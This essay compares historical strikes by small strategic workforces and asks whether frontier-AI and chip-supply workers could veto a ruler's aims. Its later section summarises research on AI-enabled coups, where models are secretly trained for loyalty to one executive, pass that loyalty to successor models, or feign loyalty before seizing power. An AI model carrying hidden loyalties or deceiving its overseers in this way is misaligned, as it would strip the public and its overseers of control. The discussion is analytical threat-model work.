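The Ulster Workers' Council called a strike on May 15, 1974, ten weeks after the British miners won. It represented loyalists, who wanted Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom. They opposed both a new regional government in which unionists shared power with Irish nationalists and a planned council to link Northern Ireland with the Irish Republic.

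The strike had little support on the first day. Loyalist paramilitaries then blocked roads and intimidated people into staying at home. The strikers were strongest at the power stations, particularly Ballylumford, the largest, where nearly all the workers were Protestants. A few hundred people there and at other stations gradually reduced the electricity supply. This let the strike's leaders decide how much power homes and factories would get and increase the pressure without causing a complete blackout at once.

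Electricity can't be stored in large amounts, and Northern Ireland could not import enough. The British army told ministers it lacked the specialists to run the power stations, and the stations' managers would not work with soldiers. Troops took over some petrol stations on May 27, but this did not help the electricity supply. With a complete shutdown approaching, the unionist leader of the regional government resigned on May 28, and the government collapsed.

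The strikers had advantages that most small workforces lack. Armed groups enforced their strike, and opponents of the agreement had won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats in the British parliament three months earlier. The British government could also give in without losing power, because the government that fell was the one in Belfast.

The strikers stopped the agreement but did not get the unionist-controlled government that many of them wanted, and London ruled Northern Ireland directly for most of the next 25 years. The 1998 settlement again combined power-sharing with formal links to the Republic. Loyalists called another strike in 1977, but most of the workers at Ballylumford refused to join, the electricity stayed on, and the strike failed.

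### Oil workers in Iran and Venezuela

Iran's oil workers succeeded where those at K3 failed. Strikes spread through the refineries and oilfields in the autumn of 1978, when mass protests against the Shah were already under way. About 37,000 workers were on strike by the end of October. They demanded higher pay, as well as an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners. Oil production fell from nearly six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million.

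The Shah appointed a military government, which arrested strike leaders and sent soldiers to the oilfields. Many workers returned in November, and production partly recovered. They stopped work again in December, and by the end of the month Iran was exporting no oil and was short of fuel at home. The army could occupy the oilfields, but it had too few technicians to run them, and many foreign specialists had left.

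By January 1979, the strikers were taking instructions from the Shah's main opponent, the exiled religious leader Ruhollah Khomeini, and they agreed to his envoys' request to produce enough oil for domestic use. The Shah left Iran on January 16, and his last government fell on February 11, when the army declared itself neutral.

Oil workers helped to overthrow the Shah, but this need not contradict Mitchell, because foreign customers found most of the oil they needed elsewhere, at a much higher price. The workers' power was over the Shah, whose government depended on oil income and whose army needed fuel. Silver points out that export workers can have this kind of power even when they are few. It is hard to say how much the oil strike mattered, because civil servants, bank employees and shopkeepers were also on strike and millions of people had joined the protests.

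The workers soon lost their power. They had elected committees during the strike, and many hoped these would help run the industry. The new Islamic government told the workers to return to work, then arrested some of their leaders and replaced or dissolved the independent committees over the next few years.

A similar strike failed in Venezuela. On December 2, 2002, opponents of President Hugo Chávez began a general strike to make him resign or hold early elections. Managers, engineers and many other employees of the state oil company, PDVSA, joined it, as did the crews of several tankers. Production fell from about three million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand. Petrol ran short, and the economy was about a quarter smaller in early 2003 than a year earlier.

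But many of the company's manual workers stayed, and they knew how to operate the wells and refineries. The government brought back retired employees, hired contractors, sent in soldiers and imported petrol. The armed forces also retook the tankers. Chávez's forces were more loyal than the Shah's, partly because he had removed many opponents after a failed coup in April 2002. He also had millions of supporters.

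The strike faded in early February. Chávez fired more than 18,000 of PDVSA's roughly 40,000 employees, including most of its senior professionals. Production recovered to well over two million barrels a day within months, though by most outside estimates it never returned to its earlier level. Losing so many skilled people damaged the company for years, but Chávez stayed in power until he died in 2013.

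Strikers in both Iran and Venezuela stopped most of their country's oil production and called for the ruler's removal. The Shah had lost the cooperation of much of the country, and eventually of his army, while Chávez kept enough cooperation from both to stay in power. In Iran, the people who operated the equipment also stopped work, whereas in Venezuela much of the strike's strength came from managers and professionals. Losing the professionals' knowledge hurt the Venezuelan oil company, but it could produce oil without them for a time.

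### Air traffic controllers in the United States and Spain

The American air traffic controllers' strike failed completely, even though controllers have scarce skills and a strategic place in production. They need years of training, and airlines can't store flights for later.

On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 of some 17,000 U.S. air traffic controllers went on strike. Their union, PATCO, wanted a raise of $10,000 a year, a 32-hour week and better pensions. Federal law barred government employees from striking, and President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return. About 1,300 did. He fired more than 11,000 others and banned them from being rehired, and in October the government withdrew PATCO's right to represent controllers.

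The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had prepared a plan for the strike. The agency used about 3,000 supervisors, the controllers who had stayed at work or returned, and roughly 900 people from the military, for a total of perhaps 8,000 to 9,000. It also told airlines to cancel many flights and spread the rest more evenly over the day. About half of the scheduled flights operated at first, and about three quarters soon afterward.

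The controllers had probably assumed that the system needed nearly all of them. A full schedule did, but about half the usual number could safely handle a reduced schedule for a time. Other unions offered little help, and airline pilots kept flying. Many Americans thought the demands were too high, and the strikers had broken an oath not to strike.

Breaking the strike hurt the government too. The FAA had expected to replace the strikers within about two years, but staffing took closer to ten to return to normal. The new controllers complained of some of the same working conditions and formed their own union in 1987.

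Spain's government forced air traffic controllers back to work after a walkout in 2010. The state airport company employed about 2,400 of them. After months of conflict over their pay, the government issued a decree on their working hours on December 3, at the start of a holiday weekend. So many controllers left their posts or reported sick that Spain had to close most of its airspace, stranding more than 600,000 travelers.

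Spain had too few military controllers to replace the striking ones. The next day, it declared a state of alarm for the first time since its return to democracy and placed the controllers under military authority. Anyone who refused to work could now go to prison. They returned within hours, and Spain reopened its airspace less than a day after the walkout began. Soldiers watched over some control rooms, but the controllers did the work. They were highly paid and had ruined a holiday weekend, so the government risked little public anger by threatening them. The decree stayed in force, and prosecutors pursued some controllers in court for years.

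### Comparing the strikes

The British miners' first two victories are separate rows here, which makes eight strikes. Figures for strikers are approximate.

| Strike | Strikers and their share | Main demand | Length | Stocks and substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British miners, 1972 | 280,000, almost all | Higher pay | 7 weeks | Large stocks, but pickets blocked many of them | Won |
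| British miners, 1974 | 260,000, almost all | Higher pay | 4 weeks, after a 3-month overtime ban | Limited coal stocks, expensive oil | Won, and the government lost an election |
| Power workers, Northern Ireland, 1974 | A few hundred at the power stations, most of the operators | End of the power-sharing agreement | 2 weeks | No stocks, and no substitutes | Won |
| Oil workers, Iran, 1978–79 | 37,000 at first, later most of the industry | At first pay and political reforms, later the Shah's removal | About 4 months, with interruptions | Little fuel in stock, too few army technicians | Won, as part of a revolution |
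| Air traffic controllers, United States, 1981 | 13,000, three quarters | Higher pay and shorter hours | 2 days until the dismissals | No stocks, but supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers | Lost |
| British miners, 1984–85 | 140,000, three quarters at first | No pit closures | 51 weeks | Large stocks, oil and working miners | Lost |
| Oil company staff, Venezuela, 2002–03 | 18,000 or more, almost half | Chávez's resignation or early elections | 2 months | Imported petrol, retired staff, contractors and manual workers | Lost |
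| Air traffic controllers, Spain, 2010 | Most of those on duty, from a total of 2,400 | Withdrawal of new rules on hours | Less than a day | No stocks, and few substitutes | Lost |

Workforce size explains little about the outcomes. The two smallest groups were the power workers in Northern Ireland, who won, and the Spanish controllers, who lost. Scarce skills don't explain the outcomes either, since controllers take much longer to train than most miners but lost both times.

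The victories and defeats differed most clearly in how many of the people able to do the work refused. In all four victories, nearly everyone who could do the essential work stopped, and the army couldn't replace them. In three of the four defeats, at least a quarter of the workforce stayed (more than half in Venezuela), and the government could fill the gap with supervisors, retired employees or oil. This fits the rule from the glassworks that a job stops only when more than *A* − *M* people refuse. The American government reduced *M* by canceling flights, and the British government got more coal from people who were still working.

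Unity may also result from strength, because people are more likely to join a strike they expect to win. The British miners of 1984 had seen years of pit closures, and those in Nottinghamshire thought their own jobs were safe. The share of workers who join a strike therefore partly reflects how good its chances already looked.

Spain is the exception, since almost no substitutes were available. Its government could credibly threaten the controllers, who had no large group on their side. The Shah also used force, but by December 1978 his soldiers faced a revolution, and he could not imprison everyone who had stopped work. In Northern Ireland, the army did not want to fight loyalists as well as the Irish Republican Army. Force seems to work best against an isolated group whose members can do their jobs under guard, and less well when the soldiers are unreliable or already busy.

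A strategic position may even work against strikers. Moody cites the labor scholar Katy Fox-Hodess, who studied dockworkers in Latin America and concluded that states are more likely to intervene in strategic industries. She also found that dockworkers' unions tend to be weak where the labor movement as a whole is weak, even though the ports there are just as important. In the United States, President George W. Bush used emergency powers in a West Coast ports dispute in 2002, and the Biden administration stopped railroad workers from striking in 2022.

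How much a government would lose by giving in probably matters too. In 1972, the British government could end the strike with a pay rise, and in 1974 it could let the government in Belfast fall. Chávez would have had to give up his own office. The Shah eventually gave up his, but only after months of protest and after losing most of his support.

Eight strikes are far too few to measure these influences separately. Six factors, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and eight strikes can cover at most eight of them. The closest comparisons, such as the miners in 1972 and 1984 or Ballylumford in 1974 and 1977, are therefore more useful than a count of wins and losses.

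### Strikes that never became famous

These cases are also a poor sample for estimating how often strategic workers win. People are more likely to remember a strike that brought down a government or destroyed a union than one that ended in an ordinary pay rise or that the police crushed within a week.

The list also leaves out threats that succeeded. In 1981, British miners got pit closures withdrawn without a national strike. Suppose 100 strategic groups are in dispute with their employers. The strongest 50 get most of what they want by threatening to strike, while the other 50 strike and 20 of them win. A list of strikes would show a 40% success rate, although 70 of the 100 groups succeeded. Perrone's results are consistent with this, since he found that strategic position was more strongly linked to wages than to strikes.

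Some strikes never happened because the workers would not support them. The NUM's leaders lost strike ballots in 1982 and 1983. Historians who study only the strikes that took place will overestimate how willing strategic workers are to use their power.

A better test would start with every group in a strategic position and then record its threats, strikes, pay and losses. Few studies come close to this. *The positional power of American labor, 1963-1977* (Wallace, Rubin and Griffin, 1989) extended Perrone's approach to the United States, but an industry's effect on wages does not show whether its workers could change a government's policy. Bittarello (2019) transcribed the full US government records of strikes in the 1880s and used them to test whether unions help workers win. Workers without a union accounted for two fifths of the strike activity. These records are useful because officials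 listed strikes whether or not they became famous, but most of the strikes were over pay and hours at individual firms.

There seems to be no comparable list of political strikes by small strategic workforces. The famous cases can show how such strikes win or lose, but they aren't a reliable basis for estimating a success rate.

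## Could the people behind frontier AI exercise a political veto?

A group has a political veto if, by withholding its work, it can stop a ruler or a company from pursuing an aim. In the strikes that succeeded, nearly everyone who could do the essential work refused. The size of that group depends on how many people the work needs, and that number is falling in frontier AI.

### The refusal threshold

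The rule from the glassworks can also be written as a share. If *A* people can do a job that needs *M* of them, the job stops only when

refusing share > 1 − *M* / *A*

| People needed, out of 500 who can do the work | Refusals that stop it | Share who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 251 | Just over 50% |
| 100 | 401 | Just over 80% |
| 10 | 491 | Just over 98% |

If ten people can keep a model running, a strike by 90% of a 500-person team would still leave 50 at work, five times as many as the company needs.

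Anthropic's technical core has roughly 780 to 2,400 people, and building a new frontier model with 2023 methods takes 68 to 128. Between 84% and 97% of the core would therefore have to refuse to work on a model to block it. If AI tools reduce the number needed to between 20 and 33, that share rises to between 96% and 99%.

These figures are based on the assumption that everyone in the core is interchangeable. If only six people understand the software that restarts a failed run, and the company needs two of them, five can block restarts by refusing to work until somebody else learns the software. Strikers would do best to recruit such specialists first, and a careful employer would train more of them beforehand.

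The threshold also covers only one company. Suppose strikers have a 30% chance of stopping any one company, whatever happens at the others. If a ruler can use models from any of three companies, the strikers must stop all three, and their chance is 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or about 3%. New chips have to pass through several stages one after another, so stopping any one stage is enough to stop production. If there are five stages with one company at each, the strikers' chance is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%.

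The real chances would not be independent, since a successful strike may encourage others and a wave of arrests may deter them. Some stages also have several companies, such as the three that make high-bandwidth memory. Still, the same determination should have much more effect among the makers of mirrors and EUV machines than among AI researchers.

### Why a small group might manage it

Some of these workers are harder to replace than any of the strikers in the eight historical cases. New EUV mirror makers probably need several years of training, while the longest of those strikes lasted 51 weeks. A government could not wait for replacements for these workers as the American government waited for new air traffic controllers, because it would have few experienced people to keep even a reduced operation going.

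In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups can act together more easily than large ones. He reasoned that people often fail to act together even when all of them would gain, because whoever does the work gets only a share of the benefit. Suppose a concession is worth $10 million to a group, and campaigning for it costs a member $100,000. In a group of 20, each member's share is $500,000, so one of them might campaign even if nobody else did. In a group of 10,000, the share is $1,000, and everyone is better off leaving the work to others. Members of a small group can also see who isn't helping.

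OpenAI's staff showed how fast a small workforce can organize. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023, and he returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. That is over 90%, enough to pass many thresholds. The roughly 70 who didn't sign might have been able to retrain GPT-4, but they would have struggled to build a new frontier model.

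But the conditions were unusually favorable to the staff. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they risked little by threatening to leave, and Altman's return protected the value of their stock. Investors were also pressing the board to take him back. A revolt against the chief executive would have lacked these advantages.

Olson's argument also applies less well to a political strike than to a pay dispute. If 500 engineers stopped a dictator, hundreds of millions of people would benefit, but the engineers would bear most of the risk. Because they would be a tiny part of the group that benefits, each engineer would have the usual reason to leave the sacrifice to somebody else.

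### Why a small group may be easier to control

A ruler who wants to keep the work going needs to win over only *M* people, and he can choose which ones. If a fifth of 500 engineers support him, he has 100 willing workers before he offers or threatens anything. Some might believe in his program, while others might dislike him but think their country must stay ahead of its rivals in AI. A ruler with time to prepare could also screen the staff, as governments already do for secret work, and move anyone whose loyalty he doubted to another project before the dispute began.

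Coercion worked on Spain's air traffic controllers in less than a day. It would probably work on data center technicians too, because a supervisor can see whether a pump is running. Researchers are harder to force, because one who works slowly or withholds a good idea looks much like one with a difficult problem, and a manager may not be able to tell them apart for months. But a ruler who mainly needs existing models to keep running can do without new ideas for a while. Staff on work visas are especially vulnerable to coercion, since losing their jobs could mean leaving the country.

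Exposing a secret plan takes fewer people than stopping it. If each of 130 people on a project has a 2% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>130</sup>, or 93%. For a crew of 20, it is 33%. A leak can bring in judges, soldiers and voters, who may be able to stop a ruler when engineers can't. AI shrinks the crew, which makes both a leak and an effective strike less likely.

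### What Anthropic's employees can vote on

A formal vote might let employees block a decision without stopping work. Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of stock, including one for employees. The table combines the company's registration statement with details from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

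| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the co-founders | 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including three of seven directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake | The other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
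| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls the limited matters "specified protections". According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If the founders can't do this alone, the employees can veto an attempt by the founders to overrule the trust.

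This power appears to concern only who controls the company, and nothing in these descriptions would let employees block a military contract or the release of a model. Even the trustees can't do that directly, because the registration statement denies them authority over strategy and daily management. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

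If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their 50.1% generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. The balance could change as founders leave. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that.

At OpenAI, directors hold a more direct formal veto. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. A few people can therefore stop a release that employees could stop only if hundreds of them refused to work. Stokel-Walker points out that having this right does not mean the committee will use it, and many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial company's board.

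### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders refused a demand from the Pentagon, with which the company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while the company wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

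The talks failed, and in February the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon began to remove Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, a judge in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one.

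The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform functions the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This reasoning matters to anyone with positional power, because a supplier's ability to withhold something can become the legal ground for removing the supplier, even if it has not sabotaged anything.

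The Pentagon had other suppliers available. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation, though it said the agreement included similar limits. Google followed in April with the deal that several of its employees resigned over, but too few resigned to stop it.

The gap closed almost at once on paper, but the Pentagon was evidently still removing Claude in September, seven months later. There is little public evidence on how well the other models did the same jobs. Anthropic delayed and inconvenienced the Pentagon, but it could not have vetoed military AI in general unless its rivals had also refused.

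The government also didn't force Anthropic to give in. The whole contract was worth about two days of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, and in November Anthropic raised about $117 billion from investors after expenses. Anthropic had many other customers, so it could afford to refuse this one. But Anthropic's leaders made the decision to refuse, so the dispute doesn't show what would happen if employees refused against their leaders' wishes.

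### If AI replaced both strikers and supporters

One company's AI replaced another's at the Pentagon, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what would happen if AI replaced the people doing the work. In terms of the refusal threshold, AI could reduce *M* to zero, and the work would then continue even if everyone refused.

Their argument starts from AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, along with robots that can do manual work. A head of state or chief executive could replace human staff with AI systems trained to obey him. Strikes would then have little effect because AI could do the strikers' jobs. He would also no longer need the allies who had helped him take power, so he could ignore them.

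Davidson and colleagues describe how this might begin without anyone planning a coup. A company builds AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers reject the limits as harmful to productivity. Later, the chief executive could tell the AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and no human engineer would be there to notice. Those models could design others with the same hidden loyalty, until some of them controlled military equipment.

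The most obvious of the argument's several assumptions is that AI will be able to replace nearly everyone. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if AI became as efficient as the human brain, one project might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. They also cite an estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1. They say this requires AI far beyond what existed when they wrote. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in November 2026 Epoch AI found none that could fully take over any of the tasks it tested, and automation of physical work is further behind.

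But a ruler might not need complete automation. Installed accelerators can last for years, so he could do without mirror makers and chip designers while he consolidated power. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. A ruler could perhaps take over with AI that replaced only the soldiers and officials most likely to resist, and then force or pay the people who maintained it to keep working.

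The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because they have to change their procedures and make sure the AI is reliable. Davidson and colleagues also expect caution, but think competition between armies could overcome it. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about AI in general, and a ruler planning a coup might accept mistakes that a hospital would not. Their argument is a better reason to expect a delay than to rule out a coup of this kind.

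The AI would also have to obey, and a model might refuse an illegal order or only pretend to be loyal. Davidson and colleagues argue that even deceptive AI could help a coup succeed for a time before taking power itself. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups and to check them for secret loyalties. If this worked, a ruler who replaced his officials with AI would still face refusals.

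Training a model to refuse illegal orders may be the best opportunity for people who work on frontier AI to exercise a political veto. A strike lasts only as long as the workers hold out, and works only while the ruler needs them. A model's refusals could outlast the jobs of the people who trained it, although a later team with access to the weights might be able to train the refusals away.

The coup argument is also stronger if one group has much better AI than everyone else. Several companies are now close to the frontier, and Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one of them. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one chief executive to control an army through hidden loyalties in its AI. But it makes any one supplier's refusal less effective, because the government can turn to the others, as it did when Anthropic refused.

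### Existing models, new models and new chips

A veto over existing models is unlikely to last. A ruler who has the weights needs only some of a company's computing power. If 100 MW of OpenAI's 1,900 MW were enough for surveillance and administration, a strike would have to shut down about 95% of the capacity to prevent this. Running 100 MW takes 25 to 100 people, and a large army could probably find that many electricians and computer technicians in its own ranks. If 41 people at Abilene refused to work, the power and cooling crew could be too small, but the ruler could run the model somewhere else.

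A sudden walkout could still disrupt a poorly prepared ruler for days or weeks. That might be enough to matter during a coup, when soldiers and officials are deciding whom to obey. Once the ruler found replacements, the workers would probably lose their leverage.

A veto over training new models is more plausible, at least against a single company. The company's leaders would have a strong reason to compromise with its researchers, especially on issues the leaders cared about less than staying at the frontier. This pressure could plausibly stop one contract or delay one release.

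Researchers would have a much weaker position against a ruler who could command several companies. They would have to organize at all of them, while he would need only one working team and could keep using the models he already had. Their refusal might slow his progress for a year or two, but probably wouldn't stop it. That delay will shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

The people behind the chip supply have the strongest potential veto. If Zeiss SMT needed half of its mirror makers to maintain production, just over half would have to refuse to work to disrupt it. ASML could not turn to another supplier. Most of these workers live in Germany, so a ruler in Washington or Beijing could not simply send soldiers to make them work. Their own government could intervene, but it might take their side.

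Their employers would be less likely to support them. Several suppliers, including Nvidia and an investment arm of TSMC, bought non-voting stock in Anthropic when it went public, so they have a financial interest in its growth. Zinner found no evidence that suppliers had used their contracts to pressure the company.

The Dutch ban on selling EUV machines to China gives some idea of what a veto over chipmaking equipment can do. The ban has held back China's chip industry for years, yet DeepSeek is only months behind the frontier, partly because Chinese developers could also get chips made elsewhere. A strike at Zeiss SMT would eventually make those chips scarcer.

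But the strike would take one to three years to have much effect, and it would affect every buyer of advanced chips. Strikers couldn't easily aim it at one ruler unless governments decided who received the remaining machines. A ruler who already had a large stock of accelerators might even benefit, because his opponents would find it harder to catch up.
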